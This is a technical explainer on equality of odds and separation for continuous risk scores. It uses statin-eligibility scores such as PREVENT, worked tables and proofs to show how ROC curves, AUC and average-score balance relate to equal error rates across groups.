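# Equality of odds for continuous risk scores

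## Risk scores, thresholds and error rates

Equality of odds is a statistical criterion of fairness for predictions about people. A yes-or-no prediction meets it when it makes each type of error at the same rate in every group, such as men and women. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* under the name "equalized odds". Many predictions are numerical risk scores, for which the criterion is stricter. Among people with the same true outcome, the whole distribution of scores must match across groups. This section introduces the statistical tools behind both forms through the example of a clinic deciding who should get a preventive drug.

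### The clinic and its score

The drug is a statin, which lowers cholesterol and so reduces the chance of a heart attack or stroke. Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2018) point out in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* that if the clinic underestimates a patient's risk, the patient may have a heart attack or stroke that treatment would have prevented, and if it overestimates the risk, it exposes the patient to side effects needlessly.

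The *outcome* Y is 1 if the patient has a heart attack or stroke within ten years and 0 if not. Y is unknown on the day of the visit. The patient's *group* A is a sensitive attribute such as race, sex or age band. The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members with Y = 1, and it can differ a lot between groups. Pfohl and colleagues followed 250,509 patients from Stanford's medical records for about three years on average and found that 0.6% of those aged 40 to 55 had an event, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 and over.

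The clinic does have a *risk score* R, a number that is higher when the event is more likely. The best possible score is the probability of the event given everything known about the patient, but a score does not have to be a probability or come from machine learning. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of body mass index (weight divided by height squared), which is a crude risk score for diabetes when someone interprets it that way. American clinics now have PREVENT, a set of equations that calculate a ten-year risk from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function and a few other measurements.

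The clinic offers the drug to patients whose score is at or above a *threshold*. Where to put the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that leaving a future heart patient untreated is k times as bad as treating someone who would have stayed well. Treating a patient whose risk is p then makes sense when pk > 1 − p, or equivalently when p > 1/(1 + k). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. A threshold of 10% corresponds to k = 9 and a threshold of 5% to k = 19. Two clinics with the same score and the same patients can therefore reasonably choose different thresholds if they weigh the errors differently.

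### Counting the errors

Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, applied PREVENT to 6,098 American adults who had no cardiovascular disease when they joined a long-running study between 2000 and 2002. Over a median of ten years 366 of them had an event, a base rate of 6.0%. Sorted by score, they look like this:

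| PREVENT score | People | Event (Y = 1) | No event (Y = 0) | Share with event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3% | 1,935 | 26 | 1,909 | 1.3% |
| 3% to under 5% | 1,090 | 40 | 1,050 | 3.7% |
| 5% to under 10% | 1,743 | 131 | 1,612 | 7.5% |
| 10% or more | 1,330 | 169 | 1,161 | 12.7% |
| All | 6,098 | 366 | 5,732 | 6.0% |

Current American guidance recommends a statin for people with a risk score of 5% or more. The bottom two bands of the table meet that threshold and contain 131 + 169 = 300 of the 366 people who had an event. The *true positive rate* is the share of people with Y = 1 who score above the threshold, here 300/366, or 82%. The same two bands also contain 1,612 + 1,161 = 2,773 of the 5,732 people who had no event. The *false positive rate* is the share of people with Y = 0 who score above the threshold, here 2,773/5,732, or 48%. The other 66 people who had an event scored below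 the threshold, so they are false negatives.

Both rates are calculated among people with the same outcome. A true positive rate of 82% means that 82% of the people who had an event were recommended a statin. This is easily confused with the share of people recommended a statin who had an event, which was just under 10% (300 of the 3,073 people above the threshold).

The table also simplifies by treating Y as fixed whatever the clinic decides, even though statins are prescribed to change Y. About 16% of the participants were already taking a statin when the study began, so a few of the people in the "no event" column may have avoided an event because of the drug.

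### The ROC curve and the area under it

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. A threshold above every score treats nobody, and both rates are zero. As it comes down, each band of patients that it passes adds to both:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above every score | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 169/366 = 0.46 | 1,161/5,732 = 0.20 |
| 5% | 300/366 = 0.82 | 2,773/5,732 = 0.48 |
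| 3% | 340/366 = 0.93 | 3,823/5,732 = 0.67 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

The *ROC curve* of the banded score joins the five points with straight lines, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal processing.) The curve for an uninformative score would follow the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the score would flag sick and healthy people at the same rate. The curve for a perfect score would go straight up the left-hand side and then across the top.

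The *AUC* is the area under this curve. Between each pair of neighbouring points lies a strip whose area is its width times its average height. The four strips have areas of 0.047, 0.180, 0.160 and 0.321, which add up to 0.708. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen person with an event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. We can check this against the table, which gives 366 × 5,732 such pairs, or about 2.1 million. The person with the event is in the higher band in 58.9% of them, and the two share a band in 23.8%. Counting ties as half gives 0.589 + 0.119 = 0.708. Using the exact scores instead of the bands, Murphy and colleagues got 0.727 on a closely related measure that allows for the timing of events. Most of the difference is presumably due to banding, which discards the order of people within a band.

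The AUC depends only on how a score ranks people. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but make accurate risks badly wrong. The Pooled Cohort Equations, the older American score that PREVENT replaced, ranked the same people as well as PREVENT did (AUC 0.730 against 0.727) but greatly overestimated their risk. Depending on the band, observed events were only 50% to 64% of the number predicted, compared with 81% to 115% for PREVENT.

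A risk score is *calibrated within groups* if, in each group, a share r of the people given score r turn out to have Y = 1. An 8% score then goes with an 8% event rate among both women and men. Calibration matters in practice because, without it, a doctor facing two patients with the same score has an incentive to treat them differently according to their group (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*).

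### Equality of odds for a yes-or-no decision

Now bring in the groups. Write Ŷ = 1 if the clinic's rule recommends the drug and Ŷ = 0 if it does not. In the definition of Hardt and colleagues, the rule satisfies equality of odds if Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. With two groups, a and b, that amounts to two equations:

$$TPR_a = TPR_b \quad \text{and} \quad FPR_a = FPR_b.$$

Here TPR_a is the true positive rate in group a, which is the probability that Ŷ = 1 for a member of the group with Y = 1. FPR_a is the group's false positive rate, the same probability for a member with Y = 0.

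In a hypothetical clinic, 100 of 1,000 patients under 65 will have an event, as will 200 of 1,000 older patients. The clinic's rule flags 80 of the 100 and 160 of the 200, so the true positive rate is 80% in both groups. It also flags 450 of the 900 younger patients who will stay well and 400 of the 800 older ones, so the false positive rate is 50% in both. Because both rates are equal across the groups, the rule satisfies equality of odds.

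Hardt and colleagues also define a one-sided relaxation, *equal opportunity*, which keeps only the equation for the people who stand to gain from a "yes". In the clinic these are the patients with Y = 1. If the rule picked out 300 of the 800 healthy older patients instead of 400, equal opportunity would still hold and equality of odds would not. In lending the equation to keep is the other one. There the event to predict is default, and the people with a claim to a loan are those with Y = 0, who would pay it back. (Hardt and colleagues code repayment as Y = 1, so in their notation it is always the true positive rate that has to match.)

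*Demographic parity*, which also goes by the name of statistical parity, is an older and simpler idea. It leaves the outcome out and requires the same share of "yes" decisions in each group. The invented clinic fails it, with 530 younger patients treated and 560 older ones. This is no accident of the numbers. The share of a group that gets treated is its base rate times the true positive rate, plus the rest of the group times the false positive rate. If both error rates are equal across groups, subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves

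(difference in base rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate),

which here is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 percentage points. So the two criteria can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the rule is no better than a lottery, as del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, also show.

Hardt and colleagues make two arguments against demographic parity that also apply to the clinic. First, a clinic can satisfy demographic parity even if it selects patients at random in one group. It could choose 530 younger patients by score and 530 older ones by lot. Equality of odds rules this out, because the lottery has a true positive rate of 53%, compared with 80% for the score. Second, demographic parity can rule out perfect decisions. A clinic with perfect foresight would treat exactly the 100 younger and 200 older patients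 who need the drug, which would violate demographic parity. A perfect rule always satisfies equality of odds, because it has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group. The second argument seems more important for medicine. Pfohl and colleagues set demographic parity aside for much the same reason, since enforcing it can keep a model from using clinical facts that bear on the outcome merely because they are also associated with the group.

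Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to compare the profit a lender would make under three fairness criteria, assuming it breaks even on borrowers with an 18% chance of default. Using one cut-off for all applicants earned 99.3% of the highest possible profit, but black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity across four racial groups earned 92.8%, equality of odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These figures are illustrations more than estimates, because "default" here meant falling 90 days behind on any account, which is far more common than default on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose this definition partly because it makes the difference between equal opportunity and equality of odds clearer.

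### One score, many thresholds

All of these definitions apply to a decision, Ŷ. When the decision comes from a score, the score and the threshold together determine Ŷ, so changing the threshold gives a different Ŷ. Suppose the invented clinic raises its treatment threshold from 5% to 10%. Even if its decisions satisfied equality of odds at 5%, the true positive rate might fall to 35% among the younger patients and only to 60% among the older ones.

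This matters because a score's threshold is often chosen years later by someone other than its developer. The American Heart Association developed PREVENT in 2023. According to its *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions*, a 2025 guideline on blood pressure set a cut-off of 7.5% for the equation for all cardiovascular disease. The cholesterol guideline of March 2026 set cut-offs of 3%, 5% and 10% for the equation for heart attack and stroke. The equation for heart failure still has none. An auditor who wanted to check PREVENT for equality of odds in 2023 would have had to guess which thresholds to test. Lenders likewise did not build the FICO score, but they commonly set a cut-off of 620 for their best rates.

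Thresholds also change over time. In July 2014 England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence lowered its recommended cut-off for statins from a ten-year risk of 20% to 10%, which made an estimated 4.5 million more people eligible. Doctors seem to have largely carried on as before. In *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin treatment on statin prescribing*, Pate, Emsley and van Staa (2020) found that the average risk of people in a large database who started on a statin was 20.65% in the year before the change and 20.27% in the year after. So even the official cut-off may be a poor guide to the one doctors use.

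Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) note in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that a doctor may weigh the score with everything else rather than apply a formal rule. A developer who doesn't control how the score is used can promise equal error rates only by equalizing them at every threshold. For this reason, Pfohl and colleagues, who were building a statin model for clinics whose cut-offs they would not control, tried to match the whole distribution of scores across groups within each outcome.

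## Matching the whole score distribution within each outcome

Hardt and colleagues move from decisions to scores by changing one letter. For a decision, they require Ŷ and A to be independent conditional on Y. For a score, they put R in place of Ŷ:

$$R \perp A \mid Y.$$

They call both conditions "equalized odds". *Classification* calls the condition on R *separation*, a term from graphical models, where it means that Y blocks any connection between R and A. The separate name is useful because decisions made at one threshold can satisfy equality of odds even when the score fails the condition on R.

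Separation requires that, among people who will have a heart attack or stroke, the histogram of scores has the same shape in every group. The same must hold among people who will stay well. The histograms for the two outcomes can differ from each other, and they will if the score predicts the outcome well.

Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, a later version of the statin paper, word the condition as a match between the groups' distributions of predicted probabilities. Their equation prints the same group index on both sides, which must be a slip, since every score would satisfy it. With the index corrected, and in the notation used so far, it is

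$$P(R \in B \mid A = a, Y = y) = P(R \in B \mid A = b, Y = y)$$

for every pair of groups a and b, both outcomes y, and every set B of possible scores.

Conditional independence is symmetric, so the condition also means that once you know whether a patient had the event, the patient's score gives you no further information about the patient's group.

### A score with three values

Suppose a clinic scores 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and the score takes only the values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Patients with Y = 1 are "positives" and those with Y = 0 are "negatives". The base rate of positives is 50% in group a and 20% in group b.

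| Score | Share of positives (both groups) | Share of negatives (both groups) | Group a: positives, negatives | Group b: positives, negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 50, 300 | 20, 480 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 150, 150 | 60, 240 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 300, 50 | 120, 80 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 500, 500 | 200, 800 |

The shares in the second and third columns are the same for both groups, so the score satisfies separation. If the clinic treats only patients who score 0.8, the true positive rate is 300/500 in group a and 120/200 in group b, which is 0.6 in both. The false positive rate is 50/500 in group a and 80/800 in group b, which is 0.1 in both. If the clinic also treats patients who score 0.4, the true positive rate rises to 0.9 and the false positive rate to 0.4 in both groups.

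The overall score distributions differ between the groups. In group a, 350 of the 1,000 patients score 0.8, compared with 200 in group b, because group a has more positives and positives tend to score higher. Matching the overall distributions would satisfy demographic parity for scores, R ⊥ A, which separation does not require. Separation also does not make the scores accurate as probabilities. The event rate among patients who score 0.8 is not 80% in either group.

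The table also illustrates the symmetric reading. Of the 700 positives, 500 (five in seven) belong to group a. The proportion is the same among positives who score 0.8 (300 of 420) and among those who score 0.1 (50 of 70).

A continuous score can satisfy separation too. In an artificial example from Hardt and colleagues, the outcome is either 1 or −1, and the score is the outcome plus random noise from a standard normal distribution. The noise has the same distribution in both groups, so the group affects the score only through the outcome. Although the base rates are 88% and 12%, a threshold of 0 gives a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16% in both groups, and a threshold of 1 gives rates of 50% and 2% in both. A medical test that detected a disease equally well in everyone would behave the same way, however common the disease was in each group.

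### Equal error rates at every threshold

Separation is equivalent to equality of odds at every threshold that all the groups share. Separation implies equality of odds at any such threshold t because the scores above t are one of the sets B in the definition. Substituting that set into the equation gives the two equations for equality of odds at t.

Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, call the resulting property "threshold invariant" equalized odds and also bound the difference in error rates when the match is imperfect. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 has a probability density in each group, and among the positives the two densities never differ by more than ε. The scores above a threshold t span an interval of length 1 − t, so the true positive rates differ by at most ε(1 − t). Each density has a total area of 1, so any excess above the threshold is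 offset below it, on an interval of length t, and the difference is also at most εt. The smaller of these two bounds is never more than ε/2. The same argument bounds the difference in false positive rates when the densities among the negatives are equally close, so a score that nearly matches in this sense has nearly equal error rates at every threshold.

The converse takes slightly more work. Fix an outcome y and write

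$$G_a(t) = P(R > t \mid A = a, Y = y)$$

for the share of group a that scores above t. This is the true positive rate if y = 1 and the false positive rate if y = 0. Suppose that G_a(t) = G_b(t) for every t. The share of group a with scores above s and up to t is

$$P(s < R \le t \mid A = a, Y = y) = G_a(s) - G_a(t),$$

and the same subtraction gives the same answer for group b. So every interval of this kind holds an equal share of both groups. For a single score t, let s rise towards t: the share of people at exactly t is the limit of G_a(s) − G_a(t), which is again common to the groups. Sets made of several separate intervals follow by addition. A standard theorem of probability covers any other set B, since two distributions with the same tail probabilities are the same distribution.

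Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, write each error rate as one minus a cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of people with scores up to t. The equivalence between equal error rates at every threshold and equal score distributions within each outcome then follows almost immediately. Hardt and colleagues state it in terms of ROC curves, which plot the same tail probabilities.

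In the example, an auditor could recover the share of positives at each score from the true positive rates alone. If 60% of positives score above 0.4 and 90% score above 0.1, then 60% score 0.8, 30% score 0.4 and 10% score 0.1. Two thresholds are enough because the score has three values. A score reported in whole percentages from 0 to 100 has 101 values, so the auditor would need 100 thresholds.

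The requirement also follows from an economic argument. The best threshold is 1/(1 + k), where k is the relative cost of a missed event, so it takes every value between 0 and 1 as k runs over all positive numbers. Requiring equal error rates whatever the user's costs therefore means requiring them at every threshold. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) starts from this idea and calls a population "ideal" if the best possible score already has equal rates within each outcome at all thresholds. In such a population, a user with any set of costs can make the most accurate decisions without violating the criterion.

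### Rules that use only the score

Decision-makers can use a score in ways other than applying a single threshold. A clinic might send only patients with intermediate scores for another test, or draw lots when a programme has too few places. Hardt and colleagues note in passing that if R satisfies equalized odds, so does any predictor derived from R alone, a result with a short proof.

Let h(r) be the probability that the rule gives a "yes" to someone with score r. For an ordinary threshold, h is 0 below the cut and 1 above it, but it can be any function with values between 0 and 1. If the score has finitely many values, then

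$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a, Y = y) = \sum_r h(r)\, P(R = r \mid A = a, Y = y).$$

The function h does not depend on the group, because the rule uses only the score. Under separation, the probabilities P(R = r | A = a, Y = y) do not depend on the group either, so the sum is the same for every group. For a continuous score, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose the clinic in the example sends only patients who score 0.4 for a further test. It then selects 30% of the positives and 30% of the negatives in both groups, which treats the groups alike but is useless for finding positives. If the clinic instead treats everyone who scores 0.8 and tosses a fair coin for each patient who scores 0.4, the true positive rate is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 and the false positive rate is 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. On average, the clinic treats 375 of the 500 positives in group a and 150 of the 200 in group b. The choice among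 patients who score 0.4 must be random. If the receptionist makes it by looking at the patients, the decision no longer depends only on the score and chance.

The argument also covers outputs other than decisions. If the clinic sorts patients into low, medium and high bands, the bands satisfy separation. A dose that rises with the score also satisfies it, as does a second score that a company calculates from the first.

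Many machine-learning models first turn a patient's record into an internal list of numbers, called a representation, and then calculate the score from it. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove that if the representation is independent of the group within each outcome, so are the score and any thresholded decision. The converse is false, because the representation can contain information about the group that the score doesn't use.

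Even when the score satisfies separation, a rule that uses the group as well as the score can still produce different error rates across groups. If the clinic treats group a at scores of 0.4 or higher but group b only at 0.8 or higher, the true positive rates are 0.9 for group a and 0.6 for group b.

### Equality at one threshold, or at a few

Equality of odds at the threshold in current use is much easier to check than separation, but it does not guarantee equality at other thresholds. Suppose that 30% of the positives in group b score 0.1, 10% score 0.4 and 60% score 0.8, with the rest of the example unchanged. If the clinic treats only those who score 0.8, the true positive rate is still 0.6 in both groups. If it also treats those who score 0.4, the rate becomes 0.9 in group a but only 0.7 in group b, so the clinic misses 10% of the positives in group a and 30% in group b. An audit at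 the higher threshold would not have revealed this difference.

Equal error rates at several thresholds do not guarantee equal error rates at others. Suppose an auditor found that PREVENT had equal error rates at the guideline's three cut-offs of 3%, 5% and 10%. Each of the four bands would then hold the same share of every group within each outcome, but the scores could still be distributed differently inside a band, so error rates could differ at a clinic that used a cut-off of 7%. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) gives the parallel result for demographic parity. If predictions can take only the values on a fixed grid, matching the groups at every grid point is equivalent to matching the whole distribution, while matching them at a few chosen thresholds is a partial form of fairness. Partial fairness may be enough if the law fixes the thresholds, but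 most clinical scores have no legally fixed thresholds.

The difference can be large in real data. Parikh and colleagues trained models on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, after removing half of the high-earning women to widen the gap in base rates. One model's representation had nearly the same overall distribution for women and men. The gap between the sexes' error rates was only 0.06 at a threshold of 0.5, but it was 0.40 at about 0.17, the threshold that best separated high earners from the rest in validation data. The model looked fair at 0.5 largely because it flagged few people of either sex. A model without any fairness constraint showed the opposite pattern, with a gap of 0.28 at its best threshold of 0.22 and 0.39 at 0.5. So neither a higher nor a lower threshold reliably shows the larger gap.

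### Equal average scores

Another shortcut is to compare averages. Kleinberg and colleagues define *balance for the positive class* as the requirement that people with Y = 1 have the same average score in each group, and *balance for the negative class* as the same requirement for people with Y = 0:

$$E[R \mid A = a, Y = y] = E[R \mid A = b, Y = y], \quad y = 0, 1.$$

They reason that if two people from different groups go on to behave in the same way, neither should get a higher score on average because of their group. They present the conditions as generalizations of equal false negative and false positive rates. That is right for a score that is always 0 or 1, because its average is the share of people with a 1. For a score with more values, balance follows from separation but does not imply it. The three-valued score satisfies separation, so it also satisfies both balance conditions,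 with an average of 0.61 among positives and 0.26 among negatives in both groups.

Two groups can have the same average score among positives but different true positive rates. Suppose every positive in group a scores 0.5, while in group b half of the positives score 0.2 and half score 0.8. The average is 0.5 in both groups. With a cut at 0.6, the true positive rate is 0 in group a and 0.5 in group b. With a cut at 0.3, it is 1 in group a and 0.5 in group b. The clinic's choice between these thresholds therefore determines which group is treated very unfairly.

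The two gaps cancel because of a general identity. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score of the positives in a group equals the area under its true positive rate plotted against the threshold:

$$E[R \mid A = a, Y = 1] = \int_0^1 P(R > t \mid A = a, Y = 1)\, dt.$$

For the three-valued score, the true positive rate is 1 up to a threshold of 0.1, then 0.9 up to 0.4, 0.6 up to 0.8, and 0 after that, which gives an average of 0.1 + 0.27 + 0.24 = 0.61. Balance for the positive class therefore requires the groups' true positive rates to be equal when averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which can happen even if the rates differ at every useful threshold. In the case with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, group a's rate is higher by 0.5 between 0.2 and 0.5 and lower by 0.5 between 0.5 and 0.8. The signed gaps add up to zero, but the average size of the gap is 0.3. Becker and colleagues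 prove that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average size of the gap is always at least as large as the difference between the average scores. A difference in average scores therefore proves that separation fails, but equal averages do little to show that it holds.

Parikh and colleagues tested the shortcut of matching only average scores on Dutch census records, using a model that predicted who had a high-level occupation. They retrained the model's last stage with a penalty on any difference between women's and men's average scores within each outcome. With a strong enough penalty, the differences fell from 0.041 among the negatives and 0.028 among the positives to 0.000 in both the training and the test data, but the gap in error rates rose from 0.055 to 0.081. When they matched the distributions of scores within each outcome instead, the gap fell to 0.024. This is weak evidence about how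 much damage the shortcut usually does, because it comes from one dataset with three training runs and the averages were close together to begin with. It does show that the problem can occur with real data as well as made-up scores.

The term "probabilistic equalized odds" can be misleading. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) defines it by generalized error rates, which are the average score among people with Y = 0 and the average of one minus the score among people with Y = 1. Having equal generalized error rates across groups is equivalent to meeting the two balance conditions. A developer could truthfully advertise a score as satisfying equalized odds in this sense even if its actual error rates differed between groups at every threshold anyone would use.

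### Several groups and other kinds of outcome

With more than two groups, the score distributions must match for every pair of groups within each outcome. If every group matches one reference group exactly, they all match each other, so k groups need only k − 1 comparisons per outcome. But real scores match only approximately, and small differences can add up along a chain of comparisons. Pfohl and colleagues therefore compare all fifteen pairs of their six racial categories.

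*Classification* points out that several sensitive attributes can always be combined into a single one, with a value for each combination. Matching scores on the combined attribute is stricter than matching on each attribute separately. Suppose the positives include equal numbers of younger women, younger men, older women and older men. The younger women and the older men all score 0.8, and everyone else scores 0.1. Half of the women and half of the men then score 0.8, as do half of the younger and half of the older patients. Among the positives, the score satisfies separation for sex and for age, but at any cut between 0.1 and 0.8 the clinic finds every younger woman who needs the drug and none of the older women. Kearns and colleagues named this danger "fairness gerrymandering", and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues,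 2026) discusses it.

Combining attributes solves the logical problem but leaves few events in each group. The Stanford records that Pfohl and colleagues used had roughly 244 events among 9,018 black patients. Splitting these patients by two sexes and four age bands would give eight groups with about 30 events each on average. Only a tenth of the patients were in the test set, so each group would have about three events there, far too few to estimate a score distribution.

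The group attribute can be continuous, such as age in years. Separation then requires people with the same outcome to have the same score distribution at every age. Comparing groups doesn't work here because hardly anyone shares an exact age. *FairReweighing* (2025) extends a measure of separation based on mutual information to continuous attributes. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

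The criterion also applies when there are more than two possible outcomes. The distribution of scores must then match across groups among people with the same outcome. For decisions, a confusion matrix shows the share of people with each true outcome who receive each prediction. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) defines multiclass equalized odds as having the same confusion matrix in every group.

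The rule must make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups, as well as being right equally often. Suppose a clinic predicts whether each patient will have a heart attack, a stroke or neither. Among patients who will have a stroke, the prediction is right for 70% in both groups. In group a, the clinic wrongly predicts a heart attack for the other 30%, who still get a statin. In group b, it predicts neither, and they get nothing. This could not happen with only two outcomes, because there would be only one way to be wrong. Grazioso and colleagues call the weaker condition, in which only the correct predictions must be equally common, "diagonal equality", since those predictions lie on the diagonal of the matrix. They criticize an earlier paper for treating it as an extension of equalized odds. They also show that equality of all the off-diagonal entries is equivalent to the full condition,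 because if every kind of mistake is equally common, the correct predictions are too.

For a continuous outcome such as income, the definition is still R ⊥ A | Y. Among people who actually earn $50,000, predicted incomes must have the same distribution in each group, and likewise at every other income. In practice, few people earn exactly the same amount. *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (2020) explains that the conditions then involve continuous densities, so testing them requires either assuming a mathematical form for those densities or estimating them from people with similar outcomes.

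## What a shared ROC curve does and does not show

If a score satisfies separation, every group has the same ROC curve. To see this, write

$$C_a(t) = \big(P(R > t \mid A = a, Y = 0),\; P(R > t \mid A = a, Y = 1)\big)$$

for the point that group a reaches at threshold t, with its false positive rate first and its true positive rate second. Separation makes both rates equal across groups at every threshold, so C_a(t) = C_b(t) for every t, and the two groups trace the same curve.

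The converse holds if "the same curve" means that C_a(t) = C_b(t) for all t, because that equation is equality of odds at every threshold. But most printed ROC curves leave out the thresholds. Two identical printed curves show that both groups reach the same points, but not whether they reach them at the same thresholds.

### Identical and matching curves

Hardt and colleagues have a name for each reading. A score has *identical* ROC curves if C_a(t) = C_b(t) for all groups and all t, which is separation again. It has *matching* ROC curves if the groups' curves contain the same points:

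$$\{C_a(t) : t \in \mathbb{R}\} = \{C_b(t) : t \in \mathbb{R}\}.$$

Two trains that run on the same track can still be at different stations at noon.

Suppose a clinic uses a blood test as its risk score. In group a, readings are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. In group b, readings are one unit too high for everyone, so the means are 1 and 3.

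| Threshold | Group a: false positive rate | Group a: true positive rate | Group b: false positive rate | Group b: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 50% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 50% |

Group b has the same rates at a threshold of 2 as group a has at 1, and the same rates at 3 as group a has at 2. In general, group b reaches at t + 1 the point that group a reaches at t, so the curves match. The AUC is about 0.92 in both groups. (The difference between a random positive and a random negative has mean 2 and variance 2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The extra unit cancels out.)

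If the clinic treats everyone with a reading above 2, it misses half of the positives in group a but 16% in group b. It also treats 16% of the healthy patients in group b, compared with 2.3% in group a. No single threshold gives the two groups equal error rates, even though their ROC curves are identical.

A shift like this need not come from a faulty test. In Hardt and colleagues' artificial example of an outcome plus random noise, the score satisfies separation. But the base rates differ, so a predictor that also knows the group can do better. The best one adds 1 to the scores of the group with the higher base rate and subtracts 1 from those of the other. Its ROC curves match, but at a threshold of 0 the true positive rates are 98% and 50%, and the false positive rates are 50% and 2%. The groups reach the same point at thresholds that are 2 apart. (Hardt and colleagues print a difference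 of 1, which would be right if they had coded the groups as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1.)

### Why the curve does not depend on the scale

Adding a constant is only one of many changes that leave a ROC curve alone. Let φ be any strictly increasing function. A score is above t exactly when φ of that score is above φ(t), so for each outcome y

$$P(\varphi(R) > \varphi(t) \mid A = b, Y = y) = P(R > t \mid A = b, Y = y).$$

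After the change, group b reaches each point on its ROC curve at threshold φ(t) instead of t, so no point disappears. No new point appears, because φ preserves order and the people above any new threshold are the same people who were above some threshold on the old scale. The curve and the area under it are therefore unchanged. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) contains essentially this proof.

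Applying φ to only one group leaves that group's ROC curve unchanged but moves its thresholds along the curve. The three-valued score from the previous section satisfied separation. If we halve every score in group b, so that 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 become 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, the two groups' ROC curves still coincide. But with a threshold of 0.5, the clinic now treats 60% of the positives in group a and nobody in group b.

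A ROC curve therefore does not determine the score distributions behind it. According to *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a work on credit ratings, essentially every smooth, strictly increasing curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is the ROC curve of infinitely many pairs of score distributions. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) accordingly describes the curve and the AUC as measures of *potential* predictive ability. Realizing that potential depends on choosing the right threshold, which may differ between groups.

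If the score distributions are continuous and have no gaps, matching ROC curves mean that the two groups' error rates at each threshold can be made equal by relabelling one group's scores. For each threshold t in group b, let φ(t) be the threshold at which group a has the same false positive rate. Because the curves match, the true positive rates at these two thresholds are also equal. Replacing every score r in group b with φ(r) therefore gives the groups equal error rates at every common threshold.

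With the blood test, the relabelling subtracts 1 from each reading in group b. A clinic that knows each patient's group could get the same result by using a threshold of 2 for group a and 3 for group b. But Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, note that decision-makers tend to need a common threshold where the law restricts treating people differently because of their group.

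Comparing ROC curves is still a good way to reject separation, because a score that satisfies separation has the same curve for every group. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, the curve for white borrowers was higher than those for the other groups, so the score predicted default less well for minorities. No increasing relabelling of that score could have made it satisfy separation.

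### Equal areas

Many audits compare only the AUCs, but equal AUCs are a much weaker condition than matching curves. If two continuous curves have the same area beneath them, the vertical difference between them averages zero, so they must meet somewhere between their endpoints. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) points out that nothing more follows about the curves, and that the auditor cannot choose where they meet.

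They illustrate the problem with a bank that scores applicants between 0 and 1 on how likely they are to repay. Defaulters have the same score distribution in both groups. Good payers in the first group mostly score above 0.8, but some score very low. Good payers in the second group never score below 0.5 and are spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1. The score satisfies an equal-AUC condition, meaning a random good payer from either group has the same chance of outscoring a random defaulter.

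If the bank lends only to applicants who score above 0.85 (a risk below 0.15), it turns away 30% of the good payers in the first group and 60% in the second. Vogel and colleagues code repayment as Y = 1, which makes these false negative rates. They would be false positive rates if Y = 1 meant default. The two groups' rates are equal only at a cut-off of 0.72, where both are 20%. At that cut-off about a quarter of the defaulters would also get loans, which the bank may be unable to afford.

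Equal AUCs can also hide the shift in the blood test, where the curves match exactly. The reason is an identity in *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026). The AUC equals one half plus the average of

(true positive rate − false positive rate)

over thresholds drawn at random from the group's own scores. This is easy to check. If we draw the threshold from the scores of the negatives, the true positive rate averages the AUC and the false positive rate averages one half. If we draw it from the scores of the positives, the averages are one half and one minus the AUC. The difference is AUC − ½ either way, so it is the same for any mixture of the two.

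The AUC therefore averages over different thresholds in each group. With equal base rates, the average threshold would be 1 in group a and 2 in group b. But a policy such as "detain everyone who scores above 7" uses one threshold for both groups. *One Curve, Different Weights* proposes averaging over the same thresholds in each group, and ideally using the policy itself.

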